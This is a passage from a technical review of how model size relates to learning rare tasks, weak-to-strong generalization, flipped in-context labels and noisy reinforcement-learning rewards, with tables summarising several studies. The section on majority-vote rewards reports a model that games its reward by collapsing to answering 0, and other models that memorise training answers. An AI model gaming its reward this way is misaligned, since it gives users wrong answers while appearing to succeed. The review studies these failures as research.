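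This is good causal evidence, because the total number of rare examples was the same and only their spacing changed. But the setup is unfavourable to rare tasks because each task uses its own features, so learning the common tasks never helps with the rare one. Real tasks overlap, and a small language model might learn a rare skill by reusing features it already has.

The critical width also can't be read as a count of features in a real model. In Huang and colleagues' network, N dimensions hold exactly N features. But according to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones*, a team at MIT has explained the benefits of size through superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

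### New tasks in real language models

They then trained language models with the OLMo design on Dolma, a public text collection. The models are labeled 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, although the actual counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion. A full run used 210 billion tokens in 50,000 batches.

The researchers added two artificial tasks to the text. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token stands for the last two digits of the sum. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs in each task and tested them on the other half, so memorizing pairs was not enough to pass.

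Task frequency ranged across the runs from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At one example per batch, each of the 5,000 training pairs appears about ten times in a full run. At the lowest frequency, each pair appears about once, so failure there might be due to too few examples.

Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks. The results for comparison depended on frequency as follows:

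| Examples per batch | What happened as general loss fell |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | All sizes followed about the same curve, and larger models moved along it with less text |
| 1 | Smaller models left the curve one by one and levelled off at different task losses, while larger models kept improving |

The first row is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes with the same loss perform alike, but the second row isn't. When the task was rare, larger models did better on it than smaller ones with the same general loss, which a threshold in average loss can't explain. The smaller models did worse even though they had seen the task more often, because they had needed more text to reach that loss.

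Larger models also did better at equal compute when the task appeared once per batch. This comparison works best between neighbouring sizes. A full run of the 20-million-parameter model takes about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The 4-billion-parameter model uses that much in its first 300 batches, before it could learn much. The levelling off is better evidence than any comparison at equal compute, because it suggests that extra training had stopped helping.

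Addition was harder. Some models showed "grokking", in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only later starts to answer new ones correctly. This happened only in the larger models, and only when the task was frequent enough.

The spacing of the comparison examples mattered here too. When the researchers inserted 100 of them every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, the models ended with a higher loss on the task. Shorter gaps between insertions made little difference.

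Huang and colleagues say they didn't test heavily trained models. Their 20-million-parameter model was trained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter, which is a lot by the usual standards, but none of these runs was as long as the million-step runs in the simple network. The small models may also have failed for other reasons. All sizes had the same initial learning rate, whereas developers usually use a higher one for small models. The larger models also had more attention heads, 32 in the largest against 8 in the two smallest, and Baherwani and colleagues found that more heads can speed up learning even when the parameter count stays the same.

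### Gradients in small and large models

The researchers looked for interference in the OLMo models by comparing gradients, the directions in which batches of text change the weights. They calculated the direction that would best improve the comparison task, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely each batch's gradient aligned with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They used only the first-layer neurons most involved in the task.

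On the batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch, whether or not the task was present.

They then measured the gradient from ordinary text alone. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient's similarity to the task direction averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly affected what the model had learned about the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09.

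This fits the idea that ordinary text overwrites rare tasks in small models, but it doesn't prove it. If 0.10 is a signed average, ordinary text on average pushed the weights slightly in a direction that helped the task, and any harm must have come from variation around that average. Geometry also explains some of the difference between the models. Two random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions, and the larger model is about eleven times as wide. That would reduce the typical overlap to about a third, which accounts for a large part of the difference in spread. Wider networks may therefore have less interference because they have more directions to use, which is close to what Huang and colleagues propose. A stronger test would be to remove the interfering part of the gradient in a small model and check whether the model then learns the task.

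### Facts about invented people

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar size limit for facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They then trained models with the Pythia design on this mixture and counted how many of these facts the models completed correctly.

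In one set of runs, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters each trained on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up a fixed share of the training data, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose rapidly to above 60%. With a larger share of biographies, the jump came at a smaller model size. The jump also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so exact-match scoring didn't cause it.

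Changing the share of biographies in the training text while keeping model size fixed also produced a jump. Models with 70 million parameters scored near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and improved steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many people to learn about, scored near zero when the share was 30% or less, but reached a score of 80% when it was 40%.

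Gu and colleagues then trained a 70-million-parameter model for much longer, on 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the text. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. The run took about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The models that succeeded with the same mixture had up to 410 million parameters and used at most 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP. The 70-million-parameter model therefore failed with at least 2.7 times as much compute as they used, so a lack of compute can't explain its failure.

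A loss threshold could still explain this result. The published formula predicts a loss of 2.78 for the 70-million-parameter model and 2.64 for a 410-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues' comparison at equal loss is better evidence of whether a loss threshold is the explanation.

"Cannot learn" may also be too strong. Gu and colleagues measured how much training a 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% accuracy as they reduced the share of biographies in its training data. At first, halving the share roughly doubled the training required. Once the share fell below about 40%, the requirement grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted. The model might eventually reach the target, but only after an impractical amount of training.

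Their explanation resembles the ranking by utility. A model has limited room for information, and it reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of room. Common patterns in web text take priority. As the model grows, the remaining patterns reduce the loss less and less for the room they take, until storing a biography reduces it more than storing another pattern.

This also suggests why the jump is so sharp. All the biographies have the same format and frequency, so they become worth storing at about the same model size. Models trained only on biographies show no such jump, and the number of facts they store grows in proportion to their size. The facts and skills in ordinary text vary widely in frequency, so they would become worth learning at different model sizes, and overall improvement would be gradual.

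Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that requires calculation. When they mixed worked examples of finding the slope between two points into a collection of mathematical text, accuracy jumped at a certain model size and at a certain share of worked examples in the mixture.

### Moving the threshold by changing the data

If these accounts are right, the size at which an ability appears depends on the model and the training text together. In the five-feature example, changing how often the rare task appears changes the width needed to learn it:

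| Share of examples from the rare task | Utility of the rare feature | Utilities of the common features | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.04 | 0.96, 0.48, 0.19, 0.048 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.18, 0.045 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.16, 0.040 | 3 |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.65, 0.33, 0.13, 0.033 | 2 |

At 20%, a network of width 3 learns the rare task but drops the third feature of the common task, which raises the loss on the common task from 0.05 to 0.25.

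Making a task more frequent in a language model's training data can displace very little other text. Each example in the OLMo experiments took up four tokens in a batch of 4.2 million, so going from one comparison example per batch to ten replaced less than a thousandth of a percent of the text. That was enough to put all the model sizes on the same curve. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

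Developers can also make each fact more frequent without training on more text. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. They kept only a random part of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, and they added shorter rewordings of the same facts. With both methods, models memorized many more facts at low mixing ratios and kept their general ability. The methods also worked on real biographies from Wikipedia.

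This is harder to apply to a broad ability such as reasoning, because nobody knows which passages teach it or how often they occur. Huang and colleagues chose artificial tasks for this reason, since a natural task can appear in text in many forms. They also note that training after pretraining can teach small models tasks they missed, so a failure during pretraining need not be permanent.

Developers often use small models to choose training data because it saves money, but these results suggest that doing so can be risky. Gu and colleagues point out that a small model may get no benefit from a specialized dataset that a larger model would learn well. A developer who relied on the small model's score would throw the dataset away.

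## Do larger models learn better from weak labels?

On many language tasks, a large model trained on a smaller model's labels comes closer to its full potential than a mid-sized model trained on the same labels. The trend reverses on chess puzzles, and size makes little difference when the task is to judge chatbot replies. None of these trends has a sharp threshold. The main experiment ranked its models by training compute, so it can't isolate the effect of parameter count.

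### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

In the setup of Burns and colleagues, the small model that supplies the labels is the supervisor, and the larger model that trains on them is the student. They first fine-tuned the supervisor on correct labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

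PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the wrong labels.

A larger student also has a higher ceiling, which makes trends in PGR easy to misread. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling rises from 80% to 90%. A student that improves from 70% to 75% still has a PGR of 0.5, while the PGR of a student that stays at 70% drops from 0.5 to 0.33. PGR is also unreliable when supervisor and student are close in ability. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, an error of one point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

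### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The students and supervisors were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Burns and colleagues took 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned each into a task with two possible answers. They also tested the models on chess puzzles, where a model had to find the best first move, and on reward modelling, where it had to predict which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

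| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in strength | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The fall on chess happened because the ceiling kept rising with student size, while students of all sizes scored about the same under the weakest supervisors. The larger students had more ability, but training on these labels didn't bring it out. Burns and colleagues got better results by using a series of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next. Accuracy then kept rising with student size. This method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

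On a task with two answers, we can write the student's accuracy in terms of what it copies:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the supervisor's accuracy, a is the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and b is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. With p = 60%, a = 90% and b = 60%, the student scores 54% + 16% = 70%.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat a smaller share of their supervisor's mistakes (b falls). This surprised them, because a larger network has more capacity to learn those mistakes and is trained to reproduce them. But when a question has only two possible answers, a student that doesn't repeat a mistake is correct, so the finding partly restates the rise in accuracy. It still shows that the larger students didn't use their extra capacity to imitate errors on these tasks.

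The students still imitated some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. Finding that peak requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment is meant to simulate.

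A student might also do well because its pretraining text contained similar questions and answers. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues ran a test with images. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a simple classifier built on a newer network that had learned without labels. PGR was still about 40% to 60%.

### Training a student to trust its own answers

The largest improvement on language tasks came from an extra term in the training objective, the confidence loss. In its simplest form, it replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

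target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, but the student answers "yes". Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3, and so towards "no". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student keeps its answer.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. For small students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because their own answers are less worth keeping. This resembles the techniques that Wei and colleagues called emergent, which do nothing or do harm until a model is large enough. But the benefit of the confidence loss depends on both the student and the gap between student and supervisor, and it grew without a clear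 jump.

### Size in the text, compute on the axis

Burns and colleagues write about student "size", but their graphs show the student's pretraining compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open models, converted between compute and parameter count by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of parameter count. A model with 8 billion parameters would then have (8/2,000)², or about 0.0016%, of GPT-4's compute. The seven orders of magnitude in compute would correspond to about a 3,200-fold range in parameter count.

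This conversion fails for models whose developers chose a different balance. It implies that a 3-billion-parameter model took four times the training compute of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B took about the same amount. Even exact parameter counts for the GPT-4 family wouldn't separate the effects of size and compute if the two rose together within it.

The smooth language curves also don't rule out a threshold, because they show the median over 22 datasets. If the ability to learn correctly despite bad labels appeared suddenly on each dataset, but at a different scale, the median could still rise gradually.

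### Results with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used 25 datasets, including those of Burns and colleagues, and set aside four on which every model was nearly perfect. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from the confidence loss at roughly this scale.

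This shows that weak-to-strong generalization also occurs outside OpenAI's models. But one pair of models can't show a trend with size, and these two also come from different companies and were trained on different text.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* comes closer to comparing model sizes. The study trained Qwen2.5 student models on step-by-step solutions to math problems, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 30.9% on five tests. The ceiling was the score of the same student model trained with reinforcement learning.

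| Student | Before training | After training on the weak solutions | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 35.9% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 47% |
| 32 billion parameters | 38.9% | 45.4% | 59.6% | 50% |

Training on the teacher's solutions added 6.7 points for the smaller student and 6.5 for the larger one, so the larger student learned no more from the same material. It seems to recover a slightly larger share, but both students were already better than their teacher before training. Keeping only solutions with a correct final answer raised the shares to 71% and 69%, a much larger effect than that of doubling the student's size.

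### Can size alone be enough?

Burns and colleagues suggested that strong students do well because they have already learned most of what they need in pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved that a student can beat its teacher without any pretraining. They studied two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second learns. The student's only advantage over the teacher is that it has far more units.

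The student does better because it learns some patterns much sooner than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−ψt)

of a pattern to which its units respond with strength ψ. At t = 5, it has learned 99% of a pattern with strength 1 and only 5% of one with strength 0.01. In the cases Medvedev and colleagues analyse, the correct answers depend on strong patterns, while much of the teacher's error lies in weak ones. A student that stops at the right time has learned the answers and little of the error. If it continues, it eventually copies its teacher exactly. The same thing may explain why Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall.

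A student can improve on its teacher only up to a limit. Let L be the teacher's squared error, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. If the teacher has made the best use of its units, its labels equal the correct function multiplied by 1 − L, plus an unrelated error. The shrinkage contributes L² to the teacher's error and the unrelated error contributes L(1 − L), which add up to L. The student can filter out the unrelated error, but it cannot correct the shrinkage because the shrinkage can't be detected from the labels. The student's error is therefore about L² at best.

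Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of training methods, a student's error can't fall below roughly the square of its teacher's error, even if the student has pretrained features. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01, but a student whose teacher has an error of 0.9 can do no better than about 0.81. With these methods, increasing the student's size can't make it learn well from a nearly useless teacher.

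Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found when students reach this limit. Their results rest on an approximation that their simulations support. For inputs with d dimensions and a target function of degree k, the teacher's error starts to fall only once it has more than about d^k units, or about 10,000 units for 100 dimensions and degree 2. A teacher with 100,000 units would then have an error of around 0.1, and its student around 0.01. In this model the threshold applies to the teacher's size, since the student is always infinitely wide. If the function has both simple and complicated parts, the parts may need different stopping times, in which case the student falls short of the limit.

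Medvedev and colleagues assume that the teacher has unlimited correct data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher a limited number of noisy examples and studied how fast each network's error falls as the data grow. The student's error can't fall faster than the teacher's if the teacher's settings are optimal, but a well-tuned student's error can always fall faster if those settings are poor and noise causes most of the teacher's error. The student can sometimes reach the best possible rate even when the teacher's error has stopped falling. These results don't contradict the L² limit, which applies to a teacher that has made the best use of its features.

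None of this proves that a larger student is always better. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why it might not be. For a simple kind of student that learns everything it can represent,

student's error = error with perfect labels + supervisor's error that the student can represent

A larger student has a lower error with perfect labels, but it can also fit more of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor has an error of 0.30. A small student might have an error of 0.05 with perfect labels and add 0.10 by copying the supervisor's mistakes, for a total of 0.15. A larger student might have an error of 0.01 with perfect labels but add 0.20 by copying, for a total of 0.21. Early stopping or a confidence loss would help the larger student more.

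The same formula implies that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai give an example in which two sets of supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to tell which case applies, so some correct labels are necessary, though sometimes only a few.

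### Larger models and flipped labels

Experiments with prompts appear to suggest the opposite. A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class and swapped a growing share of the labels, so that a positive film review was labelled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy well below 50% means the model has adopted the swapped labels.

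When every label was wrong, small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a word normally means emerges with scale.

Their results make a threshold in parameter count unlikely. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing, so they counted it as a "small" model. They didn't know how large text-davinci-002 was. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions, never fell below guessing at any size, although it has the same parameter counts as PaLM. Among the PaLM models, training compute also rises with parameter count.

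Later studies confirm the trend but not a threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that flipped labels again affected larger models more, in tests of Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It explains this with a simplified model in which a small network keeps only the most important features of its input, while a large one also keeps the rest and any noise they carry. If 4 of 64 features are important, the small network takes in about 43% as much noise as the large one. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually do significantly worse at learning flipped labels than normal ones.

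*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave eight models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, up to eight examples in the prompt. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews fell from about 93% to 48%, so it neither resisted the labels nor followed them. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't override the meanings of labels, and cites an "override rate" of zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. Most of the models had also been instruction-tuned, which made PaLM more resistant to flipped labels.

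Some very small models do learn flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned them on some tasks.

### Following labels and seeing through them

A model might answer by the rule that best fits its labels, or it might answer correctly even when the labels are wrong. If most labels are right and the mistakes have no simple pattern, the best-fitting rule is usually the true one, so both kinds of model give the same answers. If every label is flipped, they give opposite answers. Being better at finding the rule behind a set of examples could therefore make larger models do better with a weak supervisor's labels and worse with flipped ones.

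The difference between prompting and training can't explain the contrast. Burns and colleagues also put a weak supervisor's labels into prompts, five at a time. Small students did badly, but the largest did at least as well as students given ordinary fine-tuning. The kind of mistake seems to matter more. In Burns and colleagues' early experiments, students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Swapping every label is very easy to imitate. The wrong answers in Rahman and colleagues' noisy rewards may be too, since the model already tended to give them.

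Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured separately how much a model follows the examples and how much it follows the meanings of the label words. They took the log-probability of the label that the examples indicate and subtracted that of the other label, once with the usual label words and once with the words swapped. Half the sum of the two results measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures the influence of the words' meanings. In Qwen3-4B these were about 2.9 and 2.5. With the usual labels they add up to 5.4, a strong preference. With swapped labels they nearly cancel, leaving about 0.3, so the model has almost no preference.

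The result for exchanged labels rose with size across four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the influence of the examples must have grown faster than the influence of the words' meanings. Yet the attention heads that look up matching examples were present at every size, and their combined effect grew from 2.1 in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest. An OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters never developed such heads or learned the task. The smallest Qwen model therefore had a mechanism that the larger OLMo model lacked, which fits an explanation based on training better than one based on parameter count.

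Small models can also follow labels too closely. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labeled "cat", then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model. The largest, Qwen3-8B, scored 86% with mixed labels and 0% when all the labels were the same.

Liu argues that the models compute the right answer and then override it. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the middle layers favoured "dog" over "cat" almost every time, but the output never did. This isn't conclusive, because the test items were all dogs and layers with a general bias towards that word would give the same result. Better evidence is that transplanting internal activity from a run with mixed labels restored most of the lost performance. This shows that the labels acted through those layers, but not that the model had already computed the answer.

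Further training can change how readily a model follows flipped labels, even though it adds no parameters. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. They did very poorly with prompting alone and significantly better with fine-tuning.

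## Does tolerance of noisy or scarce rewards depend on model size?

A student trained on weak labels copies another model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts, so its existing abilities matter more. In the experiments so far, the content of a model's earlier training is a better predictor of how well it tolerates weak rewards than its parameter count or training compute. Size may still matter at the start, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from.

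### How attempts become a training signal

Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each usually earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

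Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

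When a stored answer is wrong, a wrong solution receives the positive advantage. If there are too few problems, the model can memorize their answers, and then all its solutions earn a reward and the training signal disappears.

### Training on eight problems

Rahman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. Some of the Qwen models, called Qwen2.5-Math, were pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The researchers trained the models separately on mathematics, science and graph tasks, which are program-generated algorithmic puzzles. They trained each model only on problems that it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so every model had something to learn from, but the models didn't all train on the same problems.

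The training sets ranged from 8 to 2,048 problems, and each standard run lasted 496 updates. To compare runs, the researchers defined a saturation step, the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows this step for runs with 8 problems and how much each model's test score had improved by then.

| Trained on | Model | Saturation step | Test | Gain (percentage points) |
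|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH-500 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | MATH-500 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | MATH-500 | 10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | SCP-Hard | 1.8 |
| Graph tasks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Largest Island | 19.8 |
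| Graph tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | Largest Island | 1.8 |

The paper gives two figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain on MATH-500, 32.1 in its main results and 42.6 in an appendix. Both are at least about three times Llama's gain. On the other graph test, Quantum Lock, Llama gained slightly more than Qwen.

For Qwen on mathematics, training on eight problems worked nearly as well as training on 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 to improve much. The Llama models reached top marks on their training problems much sooner than Qwen but improved less on most of the tests. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama memorized the eight answers, while Qwen kept finding better ways to solve the problems. Longer training didn't make up the difference, because the Llama model's mathematics scores stopped rising once its reward saturated.

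### Wrong answers and missing answers

Each wrong stored answer was the model's own most common mistake across 96 solutions. Noise rates went up to 90%, and to 100% in some Qwen runs. With noise rates up to 30%, most models did about as well as with clean rewards. Qwen still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the stored answers were wrong. Llama's results got worse at noise rates of 50% and above, as did Qwen's on graph tasks.

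A model can learn from answers that are mostly wrong because the problems share methods. A method that solves one correctly labeled problem often helps with others, so the lessons from these problems add up. The wrong answers have less in common, and a model can fit them only by memorizing each one. Llama seems to have memorized wrong answers on mathematics, since its training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise rate.

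The third test used no stored answers. Instead, it used majority voting, which rewarded an attempt if its answer matched the most common one among 16 attempts. This helped only the Qwen2.5-Math models. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still answered 0. Because all its attempts agreed, each earned the full reward. Rewarding the model's confidence instead of agreement led to collapse in every case.

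### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that on mathematics, the Llama models that failed produced more varied solutions than Qwen, so trying too few approaches probably doesn't explain the failure. They then measured faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. They used OpenAI's o3 to label each solution as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned.

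Llama's correct answers on mathematics often followed from reasoning that didn't support them, which is consistent with memorization. On science, however, all the models had high faithfulness, and on graph tasks Qwen and Llama were about equal. Distinguishing the models there required measuring the variety of approaches among faithful solutions only.

This makes faithfulness a less convincing predictor than the mathematics results suggest. The study compared only a few models in each subject, and each measurement used 128 solutions to eight problems. The judge agreed fairly well with two other models, but that check covered only 16 outputs at each of three points in one run. A better test is to change how a model reasons before reinforcement learning and see whether its tolerance also changes.

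### Counting the compute

Qwen2.5-1.5B coped better with weak rewards than Llama-3.2-3B, a result that pretraining compute, parameter count and loss can't explain on their own.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Result with weak rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Still improves with 70% wrong answers |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | The same, and improves with majority voting |
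| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Collapses with majority voting on science |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Gets worse from 50% wrong answers |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B are useful to compare because they come from the same company. The larger model has twice the parameters and used nearly twice the compute, yet majority voting improved the smaller model on science and made the larger one much worse. The smaller model's main known advantage is that it was trained on extra mathematical text.

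Reinforcement learning adds almost nothing to these totals. A standard run produces at most about 520 million tokens of solutions. Generating them and training on them takes roughly 10^19 FLOP for a 3-billion-parameter model, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute.

### Changing a model without changing its size

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.2-3B tolerant of weak rewards without changing its size. They started from the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and varied two steps before reinforcement learning. They first trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all copies on example solutions to the same 43,500 problems, which included long step-by-step reasoning traces for some copies and only the finished solutions for the others.

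| Extra mathematical text | Reasoning traces | Eight problems | Majority voting | 70% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| No | Yes | Modest gain | Modest gain | No meaningful gain |
| Yes | No | No substantial gain | No substantial gain | Modest gain |
| Yes | Yes | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

The instruction-tuned version showed no such improvement: its scores stayed flat or fell in all three settings.

 

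The two steps take very little compute. By the 6ND formula, training on 52 billion tokens takes about 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.6% of the compute used for the model's original pretraining. Training on the reasoning traces, which total about a billion tokens, adds another 0.01%. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the traces.

This experiment is the best evidence in the study, because the parameter count never changed and the compute hardly did. It also counts against average pretraining loss as the explanation, because the copies in the last two rows had been trained on the same text and had the same pretraining loss, yet only those then trained on reasoning traces improved substantially in all three settings. Training on traces also made the reasoning more faithful, as the researchers had predicted. But long worked solutions can also teach other skills, such as checking one's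 work, so the experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a minimum model size. The researchers tried these steps only on a 3-billion-parameter model and only on mathematics, and a much smaller model might not have benefited.

### Is the comparison between Qwen and Llama fair?

The compute figure for Llama-3.2-3B is misleading, because Meta didn't train the model from scratch. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta removed parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then trained the smaller model to match the next-token predictions of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. The training text was "up to 9 trillion tokens", according to NVIDIA's *Model Information*.

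If both larger models processed all of that text, their forward passes took 2 × (78 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12), or about 1.4 × 10^24, FLOP. That is nearly nine times the small model's own training compute, even without the compute used to train the larger models. Llama and Qwen were therefore not really matched on compute. Including the forward passes raises Llama's total, which makes its poorer results even harder to explain by a lack of compute.

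Removing parts of the network might itself have made the model less tolerant, but that can't be the whole explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had not cut down, also saturated sooner than Qwen and depended more on the number of problems, although it applied what it learned to other subjects better than the 3-billion-parameter model did.

A more serious objection is that Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word.

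| Model | MATH-500 problems completed exactly | LiveMathBench problems completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% |

The LiveMathBench problems were newer than the Qwen models, so the contrast with MATH-500 is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question.

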